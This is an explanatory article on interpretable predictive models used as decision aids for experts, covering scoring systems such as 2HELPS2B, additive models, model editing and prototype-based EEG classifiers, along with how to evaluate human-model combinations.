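# Domain-specific interpretable models as decision support for human experts

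## What an interpretable decision aid is and how its value is measured

A domain-specific interpretable model is a predictive model built for one field and simple or structured enough for a person in that field to follow its calculation. It usually serves as a decision aid for a doctor, judge or other expert, who makes the final decision. Supporters claim that experts decide better with such aids, and that seeing the calculation is part of the reason. These claims need different evidence, so a study can support the first without settling the second.

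A hospital checklist called 2HELPS2B is an example of such an aid. Some inpatients have seizures with no outward sign, which doctors can detect only with an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Long recordings are costly and occupy machines, so someone has to decide when to stop. *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting* (Valaparla, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes how three hospital campuses in Texas added 2HELPS2B to their EEG reports in January 2025. The specialist who reads the first stretch of recording checks six items. Five are worth one point each, including an earlier seizure and isolated spikes or sharp waves in the trace. The sixth, short bursts of rhythmic activity that may themselves be seizures, is worth two. A patient with an earlier seizure and isolated spikes scores 2, which corresponds to a 27% risk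 of a seizure and a recommendation to record for at least 24 hours. The treating team, which often has little EEG training, then decides how long to record.

After the change, the average recording for low-scoring patients became 22.5% shorter. Patients who scored 0 still stayed on the machine for 16.4 hours on average, although the recommended time was one hour. The hospitals had no control group, and the specialists received lectures and reminders along with the checklist, so it is unknown how much of the reduction came from the score itself. The result also doesn't show whether making the calculation visible mattered. The specialist who ticked the items saw how the points added up, but the treating teams received the total, the risk and the recommended time, which is close to a bare prediction.

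### Interpretable models, opaque models and explanations

2HELPS2B is an interpretable model because a person in the field can follow the model's own calculation without a separate explanation. Rudin (2018) writes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that a model can be opaque, or a "black box", because its function is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because its owner keeps it secret. Deep neural networks, which pass their input through many layers of calculation, are the usual example of the first kind. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate the chance of a new arrest, is an example of the second. Based on its documentation, Rudin thinks COMPAS would count as interpretable if the company published the model.

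A post-hoc explanation is an account of an opaque model's output that a second method produces afterwards. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) surveys the common methods. SHAP credits each input with a share of the prediction, using a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. LIME fits a simple linear model to the opaque model's behaviour around one case and presents the simple model's weights as the explanation. Heat maps, or saliency maps, colour the parts of an image that most affected the output.

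An explanation is faithful if it matches how the model actually computed its answer, not just the answer itself. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts new arrests from age and criminal record but does not use race. Because both inputs are correlated with race in the data, a second model could reproduce many of the predictions from race, and the resulting explanation would cite a factor that the first model never used. Rudin prefers interpretable models for high-stakes decisions partly because their explanations are faithful by construction. However, a model can be badly built even if its explanation is faithful.

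Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one case, such as why this patient's risk came out at 27%, while a global explanation covers how the model treats any case. Garouani and colleagues class LIME as local and SHAP as capable of both. In a short point score, local and global explanations are nearly the same, because the checklist is the whole model and the ticked items explain one patient's score. They can differ more in larger interpretable models. Rudin notes that a model made of if-then rules can be large while the explanation of each case stays small.

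### What "domain-specific" adds

Rudin holds that interpretability has no all-purpose definition, because a restriction on a model that helps in one field may be useless in another. A model used as a checklist should have few inputs. Other models may need to obey a physical law, or to ensure that predicted risk never falls as a certain input rises. Choosing the restriction requires knowledge of the field, and building an interpretable model takes longer than fitting an opaque one to the same data.

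The checklist for EEGs shows what people in the field contribute. Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score*, tested it on 2,111 patients at six centres. Its inputs are patterns that EEG readers already name in a standard vocabulary and on which they largely agree. One item gives a point for any repeating pattern faster than two cycles a second, but makes an exception for a type of slow wave whose speed has no association with seizures. The output also suits the decision at hand. Eight totals are possible, and Struck and colleagues grouped them into three levels, drawing on early clinical experience. To each level they attached the recording time that brings the risk of missing a later seizure below 5%: one hour for a score of 0, 12 hours for a score of 1, and at least 24 hours for anything higher. (The Texas hospitals counted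 a score of 2 as low risk; Struck and colleagues count it as high.)

It is also easier to see what an interpretable model leaves out. Struck and colleagues had excluded patients whose EEG was used to forecast recovery after cardiac arrest. In Texas, most of the low-scoring patients with recordings longer than a day were in intensive care after a cardiac arrest, and Valaparla and colleagues suspect that their doctors wanted the EEG to forecast recovery. A doctor who departs from the recommended recording time in such a case may be using the aid correctly.

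### From Meehl to learned models

Comparisons between experts and formulas are much older than machine learning. In 1928 the sociologist Burgess took the records of 3,000 Illinois parolees and counted how many of 21 factors were favourable or unfavourable for each man. Three prison psychiatrists who also judged parolees did slightly better than the count at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure, and they left a sizeable fraction of cases undecided. The psychologist Paul Meehl gathered about 20 comparisons between experts and formulas in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the formula equalled or beat the expert in all of them, after the correction of one study that Meehl had first scored for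 the clinicians. By 1996 the tally had reached 136 studies. The formula was clearly better in 64, the two were about equal in another 64, and the expert was clearly better in eight, where "clearly" meant a gap of roughly 60% correct against 50%. In most of these studies the expert had more information than the formula.

In 1979 Dawes showed, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, that even a crude formula could predict better than experts. At the University of Oregon, an admissions committee's judgements of psychology students had a correlation of 0.19 with the faculty's later ratings, though that comparison covered only 23 students. An equally weighted sum of test score, grades and college selectivity had a correlation of 0.48. Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing and coding the relevant variables but bad at combining them. In one study he cites,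 doctors coded biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression on the doctors' codings did. Later researchers still had people choose and code the variables, but used learning algorithms to set the weights. RiskSLIM, a method that searches for small whole-number points, produced 2HELPS2B from 5,427 EEG studies, and the result looks like something a neurologist might have written by hand. Neural networks also learn the features themselves from raw images and signals, a task Dawes had left to people, and much of today's opacity comes from this.

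### Four conditions and what each pair can show

Burgess, Meehl and Dawes compared an expert alone with a formula alone. A decision aid combines the two, and a full study of such an aid needs four conditions: the expert alone, the model alone, the expert with prediction-only advice, and the expert with both prediction and explanation. Prediction-only advice is the model's output without reasons, though it may include a confidence figure.

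| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Model alone against expert alone | Which of them predicts better? |
| Expert with prediction only against expert alone | Does the bare prediction help? |
| Expert with prediction and explanation against expert alone | Does the aid as a whole help? |
| Expert with prediction and explanation against expert with prediction only | Does the explanation add anything? |
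| Expert with the aid against the better of expert alone and model alone | Is there complementary performance? |

Complementary performance means that a person and a model together do better than either does alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, call this "synergy", and use "human augmentation" for the weaker result that people do better with the aid than without it. Augmentation can be the right standard where law, ethics or safety requires a person to decide. It is also easier to test, because it doesn't require a score for the model alone. For a later survey of experiments with generative AI, reported in *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) collected 1,955 measured effects, only 171 of which included a result for the AI alone. The survey left out simple predictive models, so the proportion may differ for the aids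 described here.

Researchers can easily misjudge how much the explanation itself helps. Suppose doctors who see a risk figure and the reasons behind it do better than doctors who have no aid. The improvement may come entirely from the figure. To find out, the researcher needs a third group that sees only the figure, such as "27%", without the ticked items. This is hardly possible where the expert fills in the checklist, as in Texas, because anyone who codes the items already knows most of the calculation. Someone else, or a program, would have to code them.

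AUROC and Hedges' g are common measures in this literature. AUROC measures how well the model performs on its own, as the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. Hedges' g measures the difference between two conditions in standard deviations, with a correction for small samples. Using standard deviations lets researchers pool studies that measured different things.

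2HELPS2B had an AUROC of 0.80 in the 2,111 patients studied by Struck and colleagues. AUROC measures only how well the score ranks patients by seizure risk. A doctor who acts on a stated risk also needs that risk to be about right, which is called calibration. Among patients with a predicted risk of 27%, 34% had seizures, and among those with a predicted risk of 12%, 15% did. Neither AUROC nor calibration measures what happens after an expert sees the prediction.

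### Why a good model and a good expert can fall short together

In a hypothetical set of 100 yes-or-no cases, the expert alone gets 70 right, the model alone gets 80 right, and both are right on 60. So only the expert is right on 10 cases, only the model is right on 20, and both are wrong on 10.

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expert right** | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| **Expert wrong** | 20 | 10 | 30 |
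| **Total** | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The expert, the model or both are right on 90 of the 100 cases, so an expert who always chose correctly between the two answers would score 90, ten more than the model alone. To score higher, the expert would have to find an error in one of the ten cases where both agree on the wrong answer, for instance by noticing a wrongly entered value in the model's calculation.

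Two kinds of mistake keep the pair below the ceiling. Over-reliance is following the model when it is wrong, and it puts at risk the ten cases that only the expert had right. Under-reliance is rejecting the model when it is right, which puts at risk the 20 cases that only the model had right. Let *f* be the share of those 20 on which the expert follows the model, and *h* the share of the other ten on which the expert holds to the original answer. If the expert never abandons an answer that the model shares, then

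pair's score = 60 + 20*f* + 10*h*.

An expert who follows good advice three times in four (*f* = 0.75) and resists bad advice four times in ten (*h* = 0.4) gets 60 + 15 + 4 = 79 cases right, losing five to under-reliance and six to over-reliance. That is nine more than the expert gets right alone but one fewer than the model does alone, so the aid helps the expert without achieving complementary performance.

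Suppose the expert cannot tell good advice from bad and follows the model at a fixed rate *p* whenever the two disagree. Then *f* = *p* and *h* = 1 − *p*, and the score becomes 70 + 10*p*. It ranges from 70 for an expert who always ignores the model to 80 for one who always follows it. Scoring higher than both the expert alone and the model alone requires discrimination, which means following the model more often when it is right than when it is wrong.

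This makes explanations harder to test. If an explanation only makes the advice more persuasive, raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.8, the score rises from 75 to 78. The expert's judgement appears to have improved, but the expert is no better at spotting wrong predictions. If the expert were more accurate than the model, the same persuasion would lower the score. Studies should therefore report the two kinds of mistake separately, along with the total score.

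To count them, the researcher needs the expert's answer from before the advice, since an expert who ends up agreeing with a wrong model may have been wrong from the start. The choice of denominator also matters. In the example, the expert began with a correct answer in ten of the cases where the model was wrong and gave it up for the model's answer in six, a rate of 60%. Over all 20 cases where the model was wrong, the expert's final answer matched the model's in 16, or 80%.

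*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, 2026) analysed ten datasets, from medical diagnosis to misinformation detection, and found that people could not distinguish correct from incorrect AI advice well enough. How well they do seems to depend on the task. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that kept the interface, the participant pool and the model's accuracy (73%) the same across several tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the model, which was still worse than the model alone. On pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the model. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust their own answer. If so, specialists should be better than laypeople at distinguishing correct from incorrect advice on tasks they know well, but two tasks that differ in many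 other ways are weak evidence for this.

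## Interpretable models for tabular data: scoring systems and additive models

Tabular data has one row per case and one column per input, such as a patient's age, blood pressure or history of seizures. Each column means something to an expert in the field, so an interpretable model only has to combine the columns in a way the expert can follow. A scoring system adds up a few whole-number points, and an additive model adds up values read from a curve for each input. A sparse decision tree reaches a prediction through a short series of questions.

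### How a scoring system is learned

Experts used to write scoring systems by hand. For example, a panel chose the items and points of CHADS2, a score for the risk of stroke in people with an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two for an earlier stroke. The usual alternative was to fit a logistic regression, a formula that turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability, and then round the weights. In *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, Ustun and Rudin (2016) proposed RiskSLIM, a method that searches for the best whole-number points directly. RiskSLIM was used to build the 2HELPS2B seizure score.

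Each case gets a total *s* = *w*₀ + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …, where the *x*'s are the inputs (usually 1 for present and 0 for absent), the *w*'s are the points, and *w*₀ is a constant that sets the starting level. The predicted risk is 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). RiskSLIM looks for the points that minimise

average of log(1 + e^(−*ys*)) + *C* × (number of inputs used),

where *y* is +1 if the event happened and −1 if it did not. The points must be whole numbers within a small range, such as −5 to 5.

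The first term is the logistic loss, which for each case is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. A predicted seizure risk of 27% gives a loss of 1.31 if the patient has a seizure and 0.31 if not. A prediction of 5% gives a loss of about 3 if the patient has a seizure. Confident mistakes are therefore penalized heavily, and minimizing the loss tends to produce a model whose predicted risks match the observed frequencies. The second term adds a penalty *C* for every input, so an input stays in only if it lowers the average loss by more than *C*. A developer who wants at most six inputs can also impose that limit directly and set *C* close to zero. Other requirements can be added as constraints, such as requiring that an earlier seizure never lowers the predicted risk.

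Rounding the weights of an ordinary regression can produce a poor scoring system. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the weights 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15 are rounded to 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Three inputs disappear, and the first no longer counts for more than the second. The weights were also too small before rounding, because the common way to get a regression with few inputs is to add a penalty that shrinks every weight towards zero. Rounding also handles each weight separately, so it doesn't use an error in one to offset an error in another. In an extreme case, Ustun and Rudin found that rounding removed every input from a model of a bank's marketing calls. The resulting score gave all customers the same 11.9% chance of opening an account. This was close to the actual rate of 11.3%, so the score was well calibrated, but it was useless for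 identifying which customers were more likely to open one.

An obvious remedy is to multiply the weights before rounding, so that the largest becomes 5. This keeps the small inputs, but it also stretches the risks. Tripling a total of 1 moves the predicted risk from 73% to 95% without any new evidence about the person. Ustun and Rudin compared this and other methods on the records of 22,530 released prisoners, with new arrests as the outcome and a limit of five inputs:

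| Method | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply, then round | 0.692 | 24.2% |
| One point for or against per input | 0.698 | 21.8% |
| RiskSLIM | 0.699 | 2.4% |

The middle row is Burgess's method from 1928, which ranks the prisoners as well as the optimised score does. This fits Dawes's finding about equal weights. Here the optimisation improved only the calibration. Equal weights do not always rank as well as optimised ones. On census data about income, a score with one point per input had an AUROC of 0.814, compared with 0.854 for RiskSLIM. Developers also cannot always fix the predicted risks afterwards. Ustun and Rudin applied a standard correction to the rounded scores, which brought the predicted risks closer to the observed ones, but in some scores, some higher totals still corresponded to lower observed risk.

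The direct approach requires a hard search, because ten inputs with 11 possible values for each weight already allow about 26 billion combinations. RiskSLIM divides the combinations into regions and calculates a lower limit on the loss in each. It discards a region when this limit is higher than the loss of the best score found so far. If no region is left, this proves that no other score within the constraints fits the training data better.

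That proof was useful when neurologists asked for a seizure score even simpler than 2HELPS2B, with at most four inputs and several restrictions on which could appear together. RiskSLIM found one with an AUROC of 0.801. The best score from rounding methods under the same rules reached 0.745, and a four-input regression with unrounded weights reached 0.742. Anyone who had tried only those methods would have wrongly attributed their lower AUROC to the four-input limit rather than to the methods themselves.

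The search can take very long, particularly when many inputs are correlated. In tests by Liu and colleagues, RiskSLIM hit a 15-minute limit on arrest data from the COMPAS tool for any score with more than two inputs. Their own method, FasterRisk, finishes within minutes. It first ignores the whole-number requirement and builds a short regression one input at a time, keeping the ten best partial models at each stage rather than only the best. It then swaps single inputs in and out to collect other models that fit almost as well. Finally, it tries up to 20 multipliers on each model's weights and rounds the results one by one, each time choosing the rounding that worsens the fit least. The risk formula becomes 1/(1 + e^(−*s*/*m*)), where dividing by the multiplier *m* cancels out the scaling, and the user still sees small whole numbers. In comparisons by Liu and colleagues, FasterRisk also had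 higher AUROCs than RiskSLIM, mainly because the multipliers let it consider many more scores. Unlike RiskSLIM, FasterRisk cannot prove how close its score is to the best possible one, and can only bound how much rounding worsens the fit.

### The seizure score, worked through

Struck, Ustun and colleagues (2017), in *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients*, built 2HELPS2B from 5,427 EEG sessions of 4,772 patients at three US hospitals. About one session in eight contained a seizure. The team started from 24 candidate variables, which it chose because earlier studies had linked them to seizures and because they were common enough in the database. It merged some that carried a similar risk and rarely occurred together. RiskSLIM could then use at most six items, with whole-number points between −10 and 10. The name is a mnemonic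 for the result:

| Part of the name | Finding | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 2H | A repeating pattern faster than two cycles a second (2 Hz) | 1 |
| E | Isolated spikes or sharp waves ("epileptiform" discharges) | 1 |
| L | Repeating discharges or slow waves on one side of the brain ("lateralized"), or separate discharges on both sides | 1 |
| P | Extra fast, rhythmic or sharp activity on top of a repeating pattern ("plus" features) | 1 |
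| S | An earlier seizure | 1 |
| 2B | Brief bursts of rhythmic activity that may themselves be seizures | 2 |

The last item is rare, but 69% of the sessions with such bursts also contained a seizure, which makes the double weight unsurprising.

The constant in this model is −3, so the risk is 1/(1 + e^(3 − score)). The next table compares the risks from this formula with the published risks and with the seizures observed in the patients used to build the score and in the 2,111 patients of the 2020 validation study.

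| Score | Formula | Published risk | Observed, 2017 | Observed, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7% | under 5% | 3% | 4% |
| 1 | 11.9% | 12% | 12% | 15% |
| 2 | 26.9% | 27% | 34% | 34% |
| 3 | 50.0% | 50% | 52% | 55% |
| 4 | 73.1% | 73% | 71% | 75% |
| 5 | 88.1% | 88% | 84% | 93% (5 or more) |
| 6 | 95.3% | over 95% | 92% | (in the row above) |

Each additional point multiplies the odds of a seizure (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not) by e, or about 2.7. A point therefore raises the probability of a seizure much more in the middle of the table than at either end.

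An invented patient, a woman of 64, is confused after a bleed in the brain and has never had a seizure. In the first hour of her EEG, the specialist sees sharp discharges repeating once a second over the left side. These add the L point but are too slow for the H point, and nothing else applies. Her score is 1, her risk is 1/(1 + e²) = 12%, and the advised recording time is 12 hours. Eight hours later the specialist notices a brief burst of rhythmic activity, which adds two points. Her score rises to 3, her risk to 50%, and the advised recording time to at least 24 hours. The specialist can see which finding caused the change and look at that stretch of the trace again before acting on it.

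Struck and colleagues tested each version on sessions held back from fitting. In the 2017 data, the score had an AUROC of 0.819 and a calibration error, the typical gap between predicted and observed risk, of 2.7%. A conventional regression under the same constraints had nearly the same AUROC, 0.821, but a calibration error of 8.9%. Here too, the optimisation improved the risk estimates but not the ranking. A regression with 21 variables and unrounded weights did better on both measures, with 0.837 and 2.0%, and the difference is roughly how much performance is lost by using a score that a doctor can add up by hand.

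The 2020 validation was a harder test because it used new patients. The AUROC fell slightly, to 0.80, and the calibration error rose to 4.0%, but neither change was statistically significant. The observed risk was slightly above the predicted risk at every score from 1 upwards, so the score somewhat underestimates risk. Of these patients, 22% had seizures. Since the risk at each score had barely changed, a larger share of them must have had high scores than in the original data.

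The advised recording times come from a separate analysis of 1,407 patients at two of the centres, where researchers knew the minute the first seizure began. They scored the first hour of each recording and tracked how the remaining risk fell over time. Stopping at the advised times would have left a 3% to 4% chance of missing a seizure within 72 hours. This figure is least certain for the high-risk group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3% to 8.6%. The times also assume that doctors accept a risk of up to 5%. Struck and colleagues calculated that a doctor who accepts only 2% would need to record for 3.3 hours for a score of 0, 29 hours for a score of 1 and 30.3 hours for anything higher. For the invented patient's first score, the stricter standard more than doubles the recording time.

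Other researchers have since used the score beyond its original purpose. *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units* applies it to routine EEGs, for hospitals where continuous recording is scarce, and *Association of the 2HELPS2B Score With Impaired Recovery of Consciousness* relates it to whether patients wake up and survive. The points were not fitted for either use, so the risk table needs to be checked again before it is applied to them.

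### Additive models

A scoring system is crude with inputs such as age or temperature. It has to say that risk jumps at 60, for instance, and is flat on either side. An additive model replaces the points with a curve for each input:

*g*(expected outcome) = β₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₖ(*x*ₖ).

For a yes-or-no outcome, *g* is the logarithm of the odds, so the curves add up to a total that converts into a risk just as a score does. A scoring system is a special case in which every curve is a step with a whole-number height. Some additive models also include terms *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) for pairs of inputs that matter in combination. A person can read each of these terms from a coloured grid, though less easily than a curve.

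Statisticians have used such models since the 1980s, mostly with smooth curves. The explainable boosting machine, which Nori, Jenkins and colleagues at Microsoft released as free software in *InterpretML* (2019), learns the curves differently. All curves start flat. The program takes the first input and fits a very small decision tree to the model's current errors, using that input alone. If the model underestimates the risk of patients over 80, for example, the tree splits near 80, and the program slightly raises the age curve above that point. It then does the same for each of the other inputs in turn, and repeats the whole round thousands of times. Each step is so small that the order of the inputs hardly matters. At the end, the trees for each input add up to a single jagged curve, which the computer stores as a lookup table. As *Explainable artificial intelligence toward usable and trustworthy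 computer-aided early diagnosis* (2023) points out in a study of eye scans and multiple sclerosis, sums of small trees can follow very complicated shapes. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) still treats the method as a leading example of an interpretable model.

To read a curve, an expert finds the patient's value on the horizontal axis and its contribution to the log-odds on the vertical axis. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) shows a model of the risk of dying from pneumonia. Its age curve runs from about −0.4 for patients in their twenties to 0.5 for those in their nineties, a difference of 0.9, which multiplies the odds by about 2.5. If a patient of 25 had a risk of 10%, a patient of 92 with otherwise identical inputs would have a risk of about 21%. Because the model adds its terms, age has the same effect on the log-odds whatever the other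 inputs are, unless the model has a pair term for age. For a single patient, the program can list all the contributions from largest to smallest, and the list is an exact account of the prediction.

Reading the whole model takes longer because the pneumonia model has 46 inputs, each with its own plot, and a sepsis model in the same paper has 90. An expert can check every plot, but nobody could remember them all at the bedside the way they can remember 2HELPS2B.

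### Pneumonia and asthma

The best-known argument for reading the curves comes from a 1990s pneumonia project. About 10% of pneumonia patients died, and according to lecture slides by Caruana (2017), the project aimed to treat low-risk patients at home and admit high-risk ones. The researchers compared several kinds of model on the same records. One kind produced explicit rules, including a rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

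The rule accurately described the records. Doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous and sent such patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment brought their death rate below that of other patients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that the team judged its neural networks too risky to use. The networks had learned from the same records and had probably picked up the same pattern, and perhaps others that no rule had revealed.

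Ordinary testing would not have caught the problem. Suppose, for example, that 5% of asthmatics die with intensive care, 20% would die without it, and 10% of other patients die. A model trained on the records gives asthmatics a risk of 5%, and any test on past patients confirms this prediction because those patients received intensive care. But if a hospital sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 8%, asthmatics lose that care and their risk rises to 20%. A model that ignored asthma would be safer to use, even though it would score worse on the test.

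Caruana and colleagues later fitted an additive model to pneumonia records, and the asthma pattern appeared as a single, visible term. The simplest option for a clinician who notices it is to set the term to zero, which gives asthmatics the risk that their other inputs imply. Raising it above zero would fit medical knowledge better, but the right value can't be estimated from the records because they contain no untreated asthmatics. Deleting asthma from the data and retraining is risky because part of its effect can shift to correlated inputs, such as wheezing. The clinician could also leave the model unchanged and use it only where it is suitable, such as to estimate how many deaths to expect under current care.

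All of this requires someone who knows how the hospital treats asthma. A reader without that knowledge might mistake the negative term in the plot for a discovery.

### Editing the curves

Wang and colleagues built GAM Changer, a program that lets experts edit a generalized additive model (GAM) by hand. The user selects part of one of the model's curves and flattens it, draws a straight line through it, or forces it to rise or fall steadily. The program immediately recalculates the accuracy, shows which patients the change affects, and logs the edit so that others can review or undo it. The model calculates its predictions from these curves, so an edit changes later predictions in a known way, whereas editing a post-hoc explanation of an opaque model would leave the model unchanged.

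Two physicians on the team tried the program on real models. In the pneumonia model, they set the asthma term to zero. They also found a sharp drop in predicted risk after the age of 100, to about the level of patients 30 years younger. They replaced the drop with a flat line. This change affected 28 of 5,000 sampled patients, a disproportionate number of them women. It turned two correct predictions into false alarms, which lowered overall accuracy by 0.0004.

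The second edit may not have been a correction. Very few patients reach 100, so the drop may be noise. But those who do may also be unusually robust, in which case the physicians removed a true pattern. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only further causal evidence could settle this. The physicians made the change because they considered wrongly denying care to a very old patient worse than giving unnecessary care.

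An edit to the sepsis model, which was trained on 26,564 children, could easily have gone too far. Predicted risk went up and down as the breathing rate rose above normal, and the physician wanted it to rise steadily. A straight line would have done that, but it would also have erased a plateau at moderately raised rates, where many children have asthma or bronchiolitis, a common lung infection, and probably don't need treatment for sepsis. Someone who knew less about children's breathing might have chosen the straight line, but the physician used a tool that makes the smallest change needed for a curve that never falls, which kept the plateau.

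Experts also disagree about what needs fixing. Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists to try the program on a model that predicts whether people will repay a loan. Applicants with almost no debt had a lower predicted chance of repaying than those with a little. Five of the seven thought this made sense, since people without debt may have little experience with loans. Two of those five raised the curve anyway, one to make the relationship steady and the other so as not to "punish people with no debt". A third kept the trend and only smoothed small bumps that looked like noise, and a fourth wanted to ask a finance expert first. The plot doesn't show whether an edit is a correction, a guess or a policy, and the log helps only if people write down their reasons.

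The participants liked the program, but they were volunteers who already used additive models. The study measured ease of use and did not test whether edited models lead to better decisions. That would be hard to test with past records, for the same reason that testing on those records could not reveal the asthma problem.

### Sparse decision trees

A decision tree makes a prediction through a series of questions. For pneumonia, the first question might be whether the patient is over 65. The next might be about breathing rate for older patients and chronic illness for younger ones, with a risk given at the end of each path. A tree is sparse if it has only a few paths. The expert follows just one path for each patient, and an input can matter on one path but not on another, which a scoring system can express only with an extra item. Older programs build the tree from the top, choosing the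 best question at each point without revising earlier choices, so a poor early choice can spoil everything below it. Newer programs search over whole trees and minimise the number of errors plus a penalty for each path, much as RiskSLIM penalises each input. Trees handle gradual effects badly because every question cuts a range in two, and a small change in the data can alter the first question and therefore the whole tree.

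### Correlated inputs, missing data and causes

When two inputs carry nearly the same information, the data can't determine which should get the points. Liu and colleagues present two scores for breast lesions that have almost the same AUROC on new patients, 0.853 and 0.859. The first subtracts two points for an oval shape, while the second ignores oval shape and adds a point for patients aged 45 or older. For a 50-year-old woman with an oval lesion and a sharply defined edge, the first gives a 6.0% risk of cancer and the second gives 9.7%, for partly different reasons. Both explanations are faithful to their models. Liu and colleagues see the choice as an advantage because doctors can pick the score that best fits their knowledge, which seems fair. But because equally accurate scores can use different items, an item's absence from a score isn't evidence that it is unimportant.

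Additive models also have difficulty with overlapping inputs. The explainable boosting machine fits its inputs in turn, so two that overlap tend to share an effect, and each curve looks weaker than it would if the other input were left out. An expert who flattens one curve to remove the effect leaves the other input's share in place. *Cross Feature Selection to Eliminate Spurious Interactions and Single Feature Dominance* (Shree Charran R, 2023) reports that redundant inputs can also produce pair terms that reflect no real interaction, and that a single input may dominate all the pairs. It proposes selecting the inputs more carefully before fitting.

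Missing data is easy to overlook because it isn't visible in the finished model. Ustun and Rudin dropped every case with a missing value from their comparisons. Struck and colleagues counted any finding that the records did not mention as absent. When clinicians do the same in using the score, the error always lowers it. If nobody records an earlier seizure, a patient who should score 1 scores 0, and the recommendation falls from 12 hours to one. An additive model can treat "missing" as a value with its own contribution, but that contribution may reflect how the staff work more than how ill the patient is, since doctors tend to order tests for patients who worry them. One data scientist in the study by Wang and colleagues had set up a program to remove such contributions automatically.

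The easiest mistake is to read the points or curves as causes. Ustun and Rudin mention as an advantage of scoring systems that users can see how changing an input would change the prediction, but changing that input in a patient need not change the patient's actual risk in the same way. The asthma term, for example, was negative because of a treatment that the model does not include. Experts may be especially prone to this mistake because they know a mechanism for most of the inputs and can think of a causal explanation for almost any curve. In 2HELPS2B, a sedative that suppressed the spikes on the trace would take a point off the score and so lower the predicted risk, whether or not a seizure had become less likely. Struck and colleagues advise doctors to keep sedation to a minimum during the first hour of recording.

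## Interpretable models for images and signals: prototypes and concepts

A single pixel in an image or a single voltage in a brain recording means nothing to an expert, unlike a column in a table. One second of EEG, sampled 128 times on each of 37 channels, consists of 4,736 voltages. An additive model could plot an exact curve for each one, but the curves would not help a neurologist. A spike that arrives a tenth of a second later has the same medical meaning but changes a large share of the voltages.

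For images and signals, a neural network has to learn the features itself, and designers try to make a later stage of the calculation interpretable. A prototype model compares the new case with stored real cases. A concept bottleneck model first predicts features that experts already have names for, then uses only those features to make its final prediction.

Both designs aim to give more than a heat map. *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection* (Storås, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025) points out that a heat map shows where the important region of an image is, but not what the region represents. *IAIA-BL* (Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues, 2021), a paper on mammograms, gives the example of a picture of a vase, where highlighting the vase helps to explain why the picture counts as containing one, but not why the vase counts as Roman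 rather than Asian.

### A prototype model, step by step

ProtoPMed-EEG classifies 50-second stretches of EEG from patients in intensive care. In *Improving Clinician Performance in Classifying EEG Patterns on the Ictal–Interictal Injury Continuum*, Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained and tested the model on 50,697 samples from 2,711 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital, split about equally with no patient in both halves. The model assigns each sample to one of six patterns: seizures, periodic discharges on one side of the brain or across both, slow rhythmic waves on one side or across both, and "other", which includes normal activity. The 124 raters who labelled the samples came from 18 centres. Pairs of raters agreed only 52% of the time on average, so the researchers treated the majority vote as the correct answer.

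The preprint *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2022) describes the calculation, which starts with a feature extractor consisting of most of an earlier opaque network for the same task. The extractor turns each ten seconds of EEG into 255 numbers, so a 50-second sample becomes 1,275 numbers. None of them has a name or a medical meaning.

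The model also stores 45 prototypes, each the list of 1,275 numbers for one real recording. Five prototypes represent each of the six patterns, and one represents each of the 15 possible pairs of patterns. The model includes pairs because many recordings fall between two patterns, such as periodic discharges that are turning into a seizure. The team tried a training method that forces the patterns widely apart, but it gave much worse results, perhaps because the patterns blend into one another.

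The model treats each list as a direction in space and measures the angle between the new sample and every prototype:

similarity = 64 × cos(angle).

Two lists that point the same way have a similarity of 64, an angle of 60° gives 32, and a right angle gives 0.

Finally, every prototype has a weight for every pattern. The weights start at +1 for the prototype's own pattern (or both of its patterns) and −1 for the rest, and training then adjusts them. A pattern's score is the sum of all 45 similarities, each multiplied by its weight. The following invented example has only three prototypes and weights of 0.05 or −0.05:

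| Prototype | Similarity | Seizure | Periodic, both sides | Each other pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure | 40 | +2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Between the two | 30 | +1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Periodic, both sides | 10 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
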